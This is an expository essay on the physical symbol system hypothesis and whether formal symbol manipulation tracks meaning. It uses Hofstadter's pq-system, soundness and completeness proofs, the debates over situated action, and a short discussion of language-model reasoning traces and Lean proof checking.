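# The physical symbol system hypothesis and whether symbol manipulation tracks meaning

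## Symbols, rules and the meanings assigned to them

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that a machine that builds and transforms physical symbols has what general intelligence requires. Such a machine works on its symbols by their shape and arrangement, yet people read the output as being about chess positions, sums or patients, and often the output is right. Logicians had studied this fit between form and truth for decades before 1976. It matters again for language models, many of which write out long apparent reasoning before they answer.

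A few ideas from logic, and a toy system with three characters, are enough to state the problem exactly.

### Types, tokens and expressions

A symbol here is a physical pattern that can occur inside a larger structure as one of many copies. Counting copies requires distinguishing types from tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* starts with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words or four, depending on what is counted. It has two word types, "remember" and "homework", and four word tokens, because "homework" occurs three times. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the terms in 1906, using the word "the" as his example. It appears about twenty times on a printed page, yet English has only one word "the". Peirce held that this one word, the type, cannot lie on any page. To use it, a writer has to put a token of it somewhere, and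 a token is a single thing in a single place, such as the ink on one line of one copy of a book.

Symbol tokens are most familiar as ink marks, but they can take other forms. Liebesman recounts an example from the philosopher David Kaplan in which someone chips a word into a large rock, and the token seems to be the space where stone used to be. In a computer, a token may be a pattern of electric charge. Two tokens count as the same symbol because they share a type, so a machine that works with symbols only has to be able to sort tokens by type.

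An expression is a structure built from symbols, such as a formula, a list or a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) defines a formal language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, with rules that determine which strings belong to it. Logicians are strict about this because ordinary sentences can be ambiguous. Suppose John is unmarried and Joe is crazy. The sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" is then true if the first two clauses belong together, but false if the last two do, because that reading requires John to be married. A formal language uses brackets to rule out this ambiguity, so the marks alone fix the structure of each expression.

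### A system with three characters

Douglas Hofstadter devised the pq-system for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book about formal systems and minds. Its alphabet consists of the letter p, the letter q and the dash. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meaning and Form in Mathematics*, a set of course notes on the book's second chapter, gives the whole system in two clauses:

- **Axioms.** `xp-qx-` is an axiom whenever x is a string of dashes.
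- **Rule.** If x, y and z are strings of dashes, then from `xpyqz` one may derive `xpy-qz-`.

The letters x, y and z do not belong to the system. They are blanks, and anyone using the system fills them with one or more dashes. An axiom is an expression that one may write down without deriving it from anything, and because x can have any length, the system has infinitely many axioms. Putting `--` for x gives `--p-q---`. Two applications of the rule then lead to a longer expression:

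```
1.  --p-q---        axiom, with x = --
2.  --p--q----      from line 1, with x = --, y = -,  z = ---
3.  --p---q-----    from line 2, with x = --, y = --, z = ----
```

This is a complete derivation of `--p---q-----`. Hofstadter calls any expression that one can reach in this way a theorem of the system.

The rule is formal, meaning that it applies to expressions by their shape and arrangement alone. Applying it means finding the q, adding one dash just before it, and adding another at the end. A person who cannot count could follow it, and so could a short text-editing script. Neither clause contains a word for number, sum or equality. If someone replaced every p with a star and every q with a triangle, in both the clauses and the derivation, each line would still follow from the one before.

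Each string of dashes can stand for the number of dashes in it, with p standing for "plus" and q for "equals". Lines 1, 2 and 3 then become 2 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5. All three are correct, although the rule only moved dashes about. An assignment of meanings to symbols, which makes the expressions true or false, is called a reading here. (Logicians call it an "interpretation", a word that Newell and Simon used for something else.) The same marks can have other readings.

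Once someone has seen addition in the system, it is hard to stop seeing it, and this can mislead them. Lecture notes from Loyola Marymount University give the string `---p-p--q------` as a warning. Read as addition, the string means 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, which is true, but the string is not a theorem. The reader's knowledge of arithmetic cannot be used in a derivation, which must start from an axiom and follow the rule. Every axiom contains exactly one p and the rule never adds another, so no derivation can end in a string with two.

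### Deriving an expression and its being true

In his 1969 essay *Truth and Proof*, the logician Alfred Tarski treats truth and proof as notions that need separate explanations. He takes sentences to be strings of sounds or written signs, and he explains truth one sentence at a time: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Because this can look empty or circular, Tarski spells out the quoted sentence as a string of three words, the first made up of the letters S, N, O and W, and so on, which makes it plain that the left half of his formula is about a row of letters and the right half is about snow. Whether the row of letters is true depends on the colour of snow and on the language, since a string that is a true sentence in one language may be meaningless in another.

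The pq-system is so small that under the addition reading one line covers the truth of all its expressions:

> `xpyqz` is true if and only if the number of dashes in x plus the number of dashes in y equals the number of dashes in z.

Derivability has a definition of its own:

> `xpyqz` is derivable if and only if it is the last expression in a finite list where each expression is an axiom or follows from an earlier one by the rule.

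One can apply the first definition by counting dashes, without using the rule, and the second by looking for a list, without doing arithmetic. Full-scale logic has the same division. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a deductive system, which records what one may derive from what, and a semantics, which records the conditions under which sentences are true.

In the pq-system the two definitions happen to pick out the same expressions. The MIT notes exploit this in their test for theorems: check that the expression has the right form, count the dashes in the first two groups, and see whether the total matches the third. (Logicians call a set of rules sound under a reading if the rules never lead from true expressions to a false one.)

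Small changes to the system can break the agreement between derivability and truth. Without the rule, `--p---q-----` is no longer derivable, though it is still true when read as addition. Adding axioms can make falsehoods derivable. The Loyola Marymount notes describe a variant, also Hofstadter's, with a second set of axioms of the form `xp-qx`. In this variant `--p-q--` is an axiom, and applying the original rule to it gives `--p--q---`. Read as addition, these are 2 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 3, which are false even though the derivation contains no mistake. Both expressions would be true under a different reading of q, but not if q means "equals". A correct derivation therefore guarantees truth only if the axioms, the rules and the reading fit one another.

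### Networks, language models and traces

Hofstadter wrote down the rules of the pq-system, so anyone can inspect them. Language models come from a different tradition, in which engineers specify the general form of a calculation and an automatic procedure determines the details.

A neural network is a long calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program compares the network's output with the output the developers want, changes the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that such networks can have billions of parameters, which makes it hard to work out what any single one is for, or what procedure the network uses to produce its output.

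A language model is a neural network for text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything by themselves. The network turns each number into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and then adjusts each vector based on the tokens around it. The vector for "bat" may at first include features related to both animals and sport, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of these vectors as encoding possible meanings, which already favors one side of a dispute.

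At the end of its calculation, the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in the text. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Most of the network's training consists of predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet.

Engineers use the word "token" differently from Peirce. He would call entry 359 in the vocabulary a type, and each of its appearances in a text a token. The engineers' usage is standard in discussions of language models.

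Many language models now produce a stretch of text, called the trace, before they give an answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue against describing this text as thought. Their argument covers only the raw tokens, not tidied accounts of them. OpenAI's o1, the first of the so-called reasoning models, hid its raw tokens from users and sometimes offered a cleaned-up summary. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed its raw tokens in full, and they often ran to pages even for simple problems.

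Models learn to write traces partly by imitation. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and train it further on worked examples, each with a problem, some intermediate text and a solution. Some examples come from people who write out their steps, and others come from conventional search programs that log each step as they solve a problem. Language models also write examples, which developers usually filter. Some developers keep a trace only if human labellers approve every step, while others keep any trace that ends in a correct solution, regardless of the steps before it.

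Developers then often add reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Kambhampati and colleagues use R1 as their example. The model receives a problem and produces a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then changes the parameters so that sequences ending in correct answers become more probable and sequences ending in wrong ones less so. The procedure typically does not act directly on the content of the trace, and it does not guarantee that the trace is correct. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and its traces tended to mix English and Chinese. For R1, the company added training data and filtering to reduce this mixing. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that models do better on many kinds of problem when they produce a trace first, but they write that the reason is less clear.

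The pq-system illustrates what such a reward leaves unchecked. Suppose the problem is to complete `--p---q`, and the checking program accepts only `-----`. The three-line derivation above earns the full reward. So does a trace that ends with `-----` but has `--p--q-------` as its second line, which no axiom or rule permits.

Anyone who wonders why the pq-system's results agree with arithmetic can work it out from the axioms and the rule. But nobody wrote out the steps by which a language model gets from a problem to an answer, and a trace that looks like a list of those steps may be something else. Both cases raise the question of why a rule that responds only to shape can give results that are right about something, and when it fails to do so.

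## What Newell and Simon claimed

In the pq-system, the dashes stand for numbers only to a person who reads them that way. Newell and Simon described a kind of machine in which a link between symbols and things is part of how the machine works. They presented it in October 1975 in their Turing Award lecture to the Association for Computing Machinery, which was published in March 1976. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* first defines the machine and then states a hypothesis about it.

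### The parts of the definition

The definition starts with symbols and expressions in the sense already given. The tokens in each expression are physically related in some way, such as being side by side. At any moment the machine contains a collection of expressions and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them, so the collection changes as the machine runs.

A clerk deriving pq-theorems on paper would come close to meeting this much of the definition. But Newell and Simon also place the machine in a world of objects that includes more than its own expressions, and they add two notions that connect the expressions with that world and with the machine's own activity:

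- **Designation.** An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the machine can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it.
- **Execution.** The machine can execute an expression if the expression designates a process and the machine, given the expression, can carry that process out. (This is what Newell and Simon call "interpretation".)

An expression designates something by giving the machine access to it. The file name `letter.txt` designates a file because a program that has the name can open, change or delete the file. Execution is a special case in which the expression designates a process the machine can carry out.

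Newell and Simon chose the word "physical" for two reasons. Such systems obey the laws of physics, so engineers can build them from ordinary components. The word also makes clear that "symbol" covers more than human language and notation.

### A list that contains another list

Newell and Simon's model of designation is the address in a computer's memory. Memory is a long row of numbered cells, and the number of a cell is its address. Suppose a program stores a shopping list in such a way that each cell holds one item and the address of the next cell:

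```
address    item       next cell
  100      bread         101
  101      200           end
  200      apples        201
  201      pears         end
```

The list that starts at cell 100 has two items, the word "bread" and the number 200. The program treats the number as the address of cell 200, where a second list of apples and pears begins.

The 200 in cell 101 designates the fruit list under both halves of the definition. Given that number, the program can affect the list, for instance by going to cell 200 and replacing "apples" with "plums". It can also behave in ways that depend on the list, such as counting the fruit and printing the total. After the replacement, a printout of the whole shopping list will include plums, even though cells 100 and 101 have not changed.

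The figure 200 designates the fruit list here because of what this program does with it, not because of its shape. In another part of memory the same digits might be a price, and no program would follow them to another location.

Execution works the same way. Suppose the cells from 300 onward hold instructions for crossing the first item off a list. An expression containing the number 300 then designates that process, and a machine can execute the expression if it can jump to cell 300 and run the instructions there.

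### Five further requirements

A machine capable of designation and execution must also meet five conditions to be a physical symbol system. Newell and Simon describe them only briefly, for lack of space, but the conditions exclude many simpler devices.

1. **Arbitrary designation.** A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever. The fruit list could just as well have started at cell 640, with 640 in cell 101. This freedom belongs only to single symbols. What a complex expression designates depends on the symbols in it and on how they are arranged.
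2. **Expressions for every process.** For everything the machine can do, there is some expression that designates it.
3. **Free creation and modification.** The machine has processes that can create any expression and change any expression in arbitrary ways.
4. **Stability.** An expression, once created, continues to exist until the machine explicitly changes or deletes it.
5. **Unbounded number.** There is essentially no limit on how many expressions the machine can hold.

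The second and third conditions together let a machine write new programs for itself, since it has expressions for all its own processes and can combine them freely. The pq-system cannot do this because its strings cannot designate the rule that adds dashes, so no derivation can produce a new rule.

Newell and Simon note that any general-purpose computer comes close to meeting all five, apart from the limits of its memory. They add that a machine defined by LISP, a programming language built around lists, comes closer still. They wanted the definition to describe machines that already existed, so that they could ask what such machines can do.

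### The hypothesis

Newell and Simon claim that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." They then explain what they mean by "necessary," "sufficient," and "general intelligent action."

Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. This covers people and any animal or alien with general intelligence.

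Newell and Simon use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized further to show general intelligence. A computer that prints payslips is a physical symbol system but is not intelligent. They claim that some program would make a large enough machine of the same kind intelligent.

"General intelligent action" means action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system can behave in a way that suits its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. Newell and Simon hold that observers can recognize such behavior by its effects, whether or not a human produces it. The definition does not require understanding or consciousness. This is one reason why John Searle's later Chinese room argument, about a man who answers questions in a language he does not know, addresses a somewhat different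 claim.

One generally intelligent system that was not a physical symbol system would refute the hypothesis's necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is harder to refute, because a supporter can always attribute a program's failure to its size or organization. It is easier to confirm, since one success would show that at least some physical symbol systems can be organized to exhibit general intelligence.

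Newell and Simon also separate their hypothesis from an older argument for machine intelligence. According to that argument, the brain is a physical mechanism and a universal computer can carry out any computation that someone can specify, so a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does. This could be true even if the brain contained no symbols. Newell and Simon make the stronger claim that the intelligent system itself has a particular architecture, which includes expressions and designation. The distinction matters for neural networks, which usually run on ordinary computers. The computer meets the definition of a physical symbol system, and a later section discusses whether the network running on it does too.

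Newell and Simon compare the hypothesis to the cell doctrine in biology, plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease. Each is a short, qualitative statement that set the terms for a whole science and left the details to later research. They remark that many diseases do not come from germs, and that the germ theory is valuable because it gives researchers a kind of cause to look for. This makes the comparison slightly awkward, because they call symbol systems "necessary" for intelligence, which allows no exceptions. An intelligent system without symbols would refute the hypothesis as written, though the hypothesis could survive as advice about where to look.

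### From meaningless tokens to addresses

Newell and Simon trace the hypothesis back to Gottlob Frege, and to Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, who tried to make mathematical proof secure by reducing it to logic. Their work led to a view of logic, and with it mathematics, as a game played with meaningless tokens under purely formal rules. According to Newell and Simon, progress began when logicians set aside everything that seemed important about meaning.

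Alan Turing's work in the 1930s automated the symbol manipulation of formal logic. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of zeros and ones and a small control unit that reads and writes them. Turing showed that one such machine can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. Emil Post and Alonzo Church started from quite different ideas and reached equivalent results, and Newell and Simon take this agreement as a sign that all three had found the essentials of computation. But the data on the tape were still inert marks that, at least on the surface, did not designate anything.

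In the mid-1940s engineers began to design computers that stored programs and data in the same memory. Turing's model already allowed for this, but it was impractical until machines had enough memory. The ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, had only twenty registers. A machine could now work on its own programs as data and then run them, so it had everything that execution required. According to Newell and Simon, it still lacked designation, which they call "the physical relation that underlies meaning".

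Newell and Simon date its arrival to 1956 and the invention of list processing, the technique in the shopping-list example. They helped invent it with the programmer Cliff Shaw. Some of their colleagues were baffled and kept asking where the data were, meaning which list finally held the bits that made up the content. There were no such bits, only symbols that designated other symbol structures. A few years later, John McCarthy's LISP turned lists into a machine-independent formal system equivalent in power to Turing's.

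Designation, as defined above, was in use before 1956. When a program of the 1940s jumped to a numbered cell, the number designated the cell's contents. Newell and Simon grant that earlier practice contained all the elements of list processing. They claim that in 1956 programmers stopped treating designation as a convenience of the hardware and began to treat it as the defining feature of what a computer does.

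### The evidence they offered

Newell and Simon insist that the hypothesis is an empirical generalization. They know of no way to prove by logic that symbol systems and intelligence are connected, and they say the hypothesis could be false. They treat building a program as an experiment, and because people can inspect a program's inner workings, a few runs may expose a flaw.

Newell and Simon cited twenty years of programs as evidence for sufficiency. Researchers had started with puzzles, games and scheduling problems and moved on to language, visual scenes, speech and the control of mechanical hands. The first successful chess programs could do little more than play legally with some sign of purpose. Later ones reached the level of human beginners, and within ten or fifteen years they were competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon saw no sign yet of a limit.

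Their evidence for necessity comes from psychology. If the hypothesis is true, people are physical symbol systems, and programs should be able to model how people think. Psychologists asked subjects to think aloud while solving problems, looked for the steps in what the subjects said, and wrote programs that took similar steps. Many of the mechanisms in the General Problem Solver, a program designed to separate general methods from the details of any one task, came from transcripts of people thinking aloud.

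Their third kind of evidence is the lack of a rival. Behaviorism and Gestalt psychology, the main alternatives, had not shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behavior in complex tasks. Newell and Simon add that both theories are so vague that one can easily restate them in information-processing terms and absorb them into the hypothesis.

The evidence for sufficiency was the strongest of the three, but it came from programs that each worked in a narrow domain, and the hypothesis concerns general intelligence. The psychological evidence showed that symbolic programs could reproduce some human problem solving, but it could not rule out that something else would too. It also relied on people thinking aloud, which suits tasks they can put into words. The lack of a rival is weaker evidence if a defender can absorb any vague rival into the hypothesis. Absorbing rivals this way caused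 trouble later, when the rivals were working machines.

### Symbols and signals

By the early 1990s, researchers associated with "situated action" were arguing that much intelligent behavior consists of direct responses to a changing environment, with little planning and no internal model. Vera and Simon (1993) replied in *Situated Action* that the systems built to support this view were symbol systems too.

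They describe two programs for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The first program works from a list of goals in its memory. To move the whole stack, it must first move everything above the largest disk out of the way, and it breaks that smaller goal down in the same way. It can produce its moves without checking the current state of the puzzle, but it fails if someone else moves a disk.

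The second program keeps no list of goals. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it there if the puzzle's rules allow. If they do not, it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. If three disks are on peg A and the target is peg C, the program starts with disk 3, which disk 2 blocks. It then tries to move disk 2 to peg B, but disk 1 blocks that move, so it moves disk 1 to C and checks the disks again. The program can continue from any position, including one that somebody has tampered with. Vera and Simon conclude that it meets every criterion for situated action. Since it consists of ordinary symbolic rules, a system can respond directly to the world and still use symbols.

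They make the same claim about Rodney Brooks's robots, where it is harder to accept. Brooks built mobile robots, which he called Creatures, that wandered around ordinary offices. They had several layers of control, each connected to the sensors and able to act without the others. In the lowest layer, sonar produced a map of distances every second. If the map showed something straight ahead, one small mechanism sent a halt command to the part that drove the robot forward. Another added up the sonar readings as if each were a force pushing the robot away, and if the total was large enough, the robot turned away. Higher layers made the robot wander and explore. The Creatures had no central model of the office and did not keep information after using it.

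Brooks held that these robots worked on different principles from symbolic AI. Vera and Simon call them "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", on the grounds that the robots turn sensory information into symbols, process them, and produce further symbols that cause movement.

The robot meets the 1976 definition at best in part. A sonar reading arguably designates the obstacle, because the robot's behavior depends on the obstacle through the reading. The case is weaker for the five further requirements. The connections between the layers are fixed, so a signal cannot come to designate whatever the robot needs it to. Nothing in Vera and Simon's description suggests that the layers have expressions for all their own processes or can create new ones at will, and the readings do not last. The definition at the start of Vera and Simon's paper does require a memory that retains symbols,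 but it omits most of the 1976 list.

Vera and Simon go further in a footnote about Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon University. One version of Navlab used ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau had trained to steer from camera images. Vera and Simon say they believe this network is symbolic too, but they don't argue for it. Touretzky and Pomerleau (1994), in *Reconstructing physical symbol systems*, objected that Vera and Simon had tried to force ALVINN into an "already bulging symbolist tent" and had "burst the seams" of the hypothesis.

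If every signal that guides behavior is a symbol, then so is the bent metal strip in an old thermostat, a physical pattern that varies with the temperature of the room and turns on the heating. Anything that responds to its surroundings would then use symbols, and the claim that intelligence requires them would be true but almost uninformative. The sufficiency claim, by contrast, would become much bolder than a claim about computers alone. If thermostats and steering networks are physical symbol systems, it implies that something of their kind, made large enough and suitably organized, could be generally intelligent.

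A stricter definition of symbols requires that they combine. In *The Hearts of Symbols*, Touretzky (1993) describes symbols as things that produce systematic, combinatorial representations when put together. He says that a model by Terry Regier, which learned spatial words such as "above" from cartoon images, contains no symbols. The model outputs a 1 when the relation holds in the picture, but nothing in it combines the outputs into larger expressions. By that standard, the sonar readings in Brooks's lowest layer are probably not symbols either. A program can add them, but the sum is another number, which doesn't contain the readings the way a sentence contains its words.

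Even if the Creatures contain no symbols, they do not refute what Newell and Simon wrote. The hypothesis concerns action with the scope of human action, and Brooks's stated goal was a robot with the intelligence of an insect by 1990. Vera and Simon say they had seen no report that he reached it, and they doubt that the approach would extend to harder problems. They mention that a chimpanzee carried to hidden food by a roundabout route can return to it by the most direct one, which seems to require some lasting representation of the area. The robots are a better counterexample to the hypothesis as people often restate it. Bermúdez, in *Physical symbol systems and the language of thought*, summarizes it as the claim that all intelligent behavior essentially involves transforming physical symbols according to rules. If avoiding furniture counts as intelligent behavior, Brooks's robots are evidence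 against that version. Bermúdez also calls the hypothesis more of a general blueprint than a concrete proposal about how the mind processes information, which helps explain why people could disagree for so long about what would count against it.

A separate disagreement concerns the brain. Newell's *Physical symbol systems* (1980) places the notion of a symbol within the theory of these machines and treats it as a further hypothesis that the same notion covers the symbols people use every day. Clancey's *Situated Action* (1993), a reply to Vera and Simon, quotes Newell on this point and says that research on situated cognition rejects the idea that structures and processes in the nervous system are similar in kind to the symbols people create. Someone could agree with Clancey about neurons and still think that a computer with the right program would be intelligent, giving up the claim that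 a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence but keeping the claim that it is sufficient.

Later assessments have mostly looked for a mixture of symbolic and nonsymbolic processing. In 2007, Nils Nilsson sorted the attacks on the hypothesis into four: that its symbols lack any connection with the world, that intelligence also needs nonsymbolic processing, that the brain is not a computer, and that much apparently intelligent behavior is mindless. He thought the first attack mistaken, because the definition of a physical symbol system had included designation from the start. Paul Rosenbloom argued in 2023 that work on neural networks and cognitive architectures (general designs for a whole mind) had weakened the hypothesis. He proposed replacing it with a hypothesis about hybrid systems, using a revised notion of symbol meant to help bridge symbolic and neural approaches.

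### Access and truth

Nilsson was right that Newell and Simon connected their symbols with things, but it is less clear how much of meaning that connection supplies. In the shopping-list example, the program can use the number 200 to reach the fruit list, but it cannot use the word "apples" to reach any apples, because it can access only what is in memory. It can copy the word, move it and compare it with other words, while a person who reads the printout takes the word to be about fruit.

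Vera and Simon extend that access with sensors and motors. In their example, some patterns of stimulation cause a system to create the symbol CAT, which designates the animal, and another symbol designates the act of petting it. They say that these links with the environment provide the system's semantics. They also note that CAT can be present when no cat is, depending on how accurately the system turns stimulation into symbols. But the 1976 definition does not mention truth or error, and whether designation allows a symbol to be wrong depends on the theories of meaning discussed later.

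Designation and truth also apply to different things. An expression designates an object or a process, such as a list or a routine. A sentence like "the cat is on the mat" is true or false, and access to the cat and the mat does not determine which.

Newell and Simon come closest to a standard of correctness in the second half of their lecture, on how symbol systems solve problems. They say that stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, a program can easily test whether a position is checkmate. But nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so programs generate many possible moves and judge them by approximate measures, which are often wrong. The test is itself a process that works on the form of expressions, so a candidate that passes is correct only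 if whoever set the test chose one that fits the facts.

The third requirement is that a physical symbol system have processes for creating any expression. A machine that stores pq-strings can therefore write `--p--q---`, which is false when read as addition, as well as `--p--q----`, which is true. Whether it writes only true strings depends on the rules that govern its processes, and the hypothesis does not specify those rules.

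## When rules of form preserve truth

Suppose a machine writes only the pq-strings it can derive. The strings derived so far are true when read as addition, but the system has infinitely many theorems, so nobody can check them all one at a time. A short proof shows that every theorem is true, and the same kind of proof works for much richer systems.

### Two proofs about the pq-system

A rule is sound under a reading if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. If a system's rules are sound and its axioms are true under the same reading, every theorem is true, and logicians call the whole system sound. A system is complete under a reading if every true expression in its language is a theorem.

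Let a, b and c be the numbers of dashes in x, y and z. Under the addition reading, `xpyqz` is true exactly when a + b = c.

The system is sound, meaning that every line of every derivation is true. The axiom `xp-qx-` is always true, because a + 1 = a + 1. The rule turns `xpyqz` into `xpy-qz-`, and it preserves truth because if a + b = c, then a + (b + 1) = c + 1. The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. A one-line derivation is an axiom, which is true. Now assume that every derivation of n lines contains only true lines, and take one of n + 1 lines. Its first n lines are themselves a derivation, so they are true. The last line is either an axiom or the result of applying the rule to an earlier line, so it is also true.

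The system is complete because every true `xpyqz`, where a + b = c, can be derived. The derivation starts from the axiom `xp-qx-`, whose groups have a, 1 and a + 1 dashes, and applies the rule b − 1 times. Each application adds one dash to the second group and one to the third, so the second group ends with b dashes and the third with (a + 1) + (b − 1) = a + b = c. The result is `xpyqz`. For `--p---q-----`, this gives the earlier derivation, which starts from the axiom `--p-q---` and applies the rule twice.

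The completeness proof covers only expressions of the form `xpyqz`. Extending the addition reading to strings with two p's would make the system incomplete, because `---p-p--q------` would be true but the system cannot derive it. Of the altered systems described earlier, the one without the rule is sound but incomplete. Hofstadter's variant with extra axioms is complete but unsound, although its rule is sound.

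The soundness proof uses a fact about numbers, that a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1, so whoever gives the proof has to know what the dashes stand for.

### First-order logic

First-order logic is the standard formal system for reasoning about objects, their properties and their relations. It has symbols for "not", "and", "if", "every" and "some", and leaves the other vocabulary open:

```
1.  ∀x (Whale(x) → Mammal(x))     every whale is a mammal
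2.  Whale(moby)                   Moby is a whale
3.  Mammal(moby)                  Moby is a mammal
```

Line 3 follows from the first two because of the form of the lines. Interpreting them means choosing a collection of objects and deciding what "Whale", "Mammal" and "moby" stand for among those objects. They could also stand for "multiple of four", "even number" and 12. The derivation would be the same, and line 3 would again be true.

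The open vocabulary can have any number of readings, so the theorems for first-order logic cover every reading at once. Let Γ be a set of premises and φ a sentence.

Rules of derivation are sound if, whenever φ is derivable from Γ, φ is true under every reading that makes all of Γ true. They are complete if, whenever φ is true under every such reading, φ is derivable from Γ.

The proof of soundness is again an induction on the length of the derivation, with more rules to check. Completeness is much harder to prove, and Kurt Gödel did so in his doctoral dissertation of 1929. Because of completeness, a program that lists every derivation from a given list of premises will eventually reach any sentence that follows from them. If a sentence does not follow, the program may search forever, and Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always recognize such cases.

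### Haugeland's motto

The philosopher John Haugeland condensed these results into a motto: "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself." He used it in a 1981 essay, *Semantic Engines*, and again in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. Syntax here means the formal rules, and semantics means the reading. The motto is true under conditions that the pq-system makes easy to list:

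1. The expressions that the machine starts from are true under the reading.
2. The rules are sound under that reading.
3. The machine really does follow the rules.
4. Each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout.

The last condition is trivial to meet with dashes but constantly causes trouble in English. "Every bat has wings; this piece of ash is a bat; so this piece of ash has wings" has the same form as the argument about Moby. Each premise is true in some sense of "bat", but no single sense makes both true.

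The motto that the semantics takes care of itself holds only while the machine is running. Before that, somebody has to find true axioms and truth-preserving rules, which requires knowing what the symbols are supposed to mean. Hofstadter did this for the pq-system. The motto also does not settle whether meaning explains any of what the machine does, which is the subject of the next section.

### From proof to calculation

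Newell and Simon described the logicians' symbol game as mechanical, though permissive. The pq rule lets a person add a dash but does not specify when to add one or when to stop. A program, by contrast, usually determines every next step. Most programs do tasks such as adding up bills or planning routes rather than deriving sentences, so "true" does not apply directly to their intermediate states.

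Newell gave a test for such machines in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), which he called the representation law. Let X be a situation outside the machine and T an operation that changes it. Someone encodes X as an expression and T as a process that works on expressions. The machine runs the process, and someone decodes the result. The machine represents the operation correctly if the decoded result is what T would have given:

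```
decode( encode(T)( encode(X) ) )  =  T(X)
```

Suppose X is the pair of numbers 5 and 3, and T is addition. In binary notation, 5 is 101 (one four, no twos, one unit) and 3 is 011. The encoded operation is addition by columns from the right, using only the digits 0 and 1:

```
carries     111
             101        5
          +  011        3
          ------
            1000        8
```

In the right-hand column, 1 and 1 give 0, with 1 to carry. In the middle column, 0, 1 and the carried 1 again give 0 with 1 to carry, and the left-hand column does the same. The last carry becomes a new digit on the left. A clerk could do this from a small table of digit patterns without knowing that the digits stand for numbers. The result, 1000, decodes to 8, which equals 5 + 3, so the law holds.

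Now give the machine a register, a row of storage cells, with room for only three binary digits. The columns come out as before, but the last carry has nowhere to go and the machine loses it. The register contains 000, which decodes to 0:

```
decode( encode(+)( 101, 011 ) )  =  decode( 000 )  =  0  ≠  8
```

Each cell contains the digit that the column rule requires, but the law fails because three cells cannot hold a number above 7. Of the 64 pairs of numbers that fit in three cells each, the machine correctly adds the 36 whose sum is 7 or less and gives a wrong answer for the other 28.

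The answers are wrong only if the machine is supposed to be doing ordinary addition. On a dial numbered from 0 to 7, moving three places forward from 5 gives 0, and the three-digit register represents this kind of addition correctly for all 64 pairs. The encoding and decoding therefore have to be fixed before the test, because someone who chose the decoding afterwards could decide that 000 means 8 and count the answer as correct ordinary addition.

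### Where the guarantee ends

A sound rule does not guarantee that the premises are true. "Every penguin can fly" follows from "every bird can fly" and "every penguin is a bird", and a checker would approve each step. A false conclusion also does not show which premise is false.

Much useful reasoning does not preserve truth. A doctor infers pneumonia from a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray, and is usually right. If another test points to a different disease, the doctor withdraws the diagnosis, even though the original findings were real. In deduction, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. A program can make the doctor's inference by a formal rule, but the rule is not sound, and how often it succeeds depends on which diseases are common. Probability theory provides sound rules for calculating one probability from others, but the starting probabilities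 must be correct.

Gödel found a limit of a different kind in 1931. It applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- A mechanical procedure can recognize its axioms and check its derivations.
- The system is consistent, which means that it never derives both a sentence and its negation.
- It can derive a certain modest body of facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

For any such system, there is a sentence about whole numbers that the system can neither derive nor refute. (Gödel's original argument required a condition slightly stronger than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough.) Under the ordinary reading, either that sentence or its negation is true, so there is at least one truth the system cannot derive. This result does not apply to the pq-system, which has no multiplication and no way to write "not".

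People often take more from this theorem than it supports. A sound system can be incomplete, so the theorem does not show that formal rules lead to falsehoods. Adding the missing sentence as an axiom makes it derivable, so the theorem does not produce a truth that no system can derive, although the enlarged system will miss another sentence. The theorem is also compatible with Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, which covers only sentences that are true under every reading of the axioms. If the system uses first-order logic, the missing sentence is true under some readings and false under others.

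### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians now apply these ideas to research. Lean is a programming language in which people, and increasingly language models, write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, which does the final check, accepts a proof only if every step follows by Lean's formal rules.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, including 1,642 open research problems, run from Google DeepMind. Lean's placeholder `sorry` marks each missing proof. A solution counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it and it uses neither `sorry` nor any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

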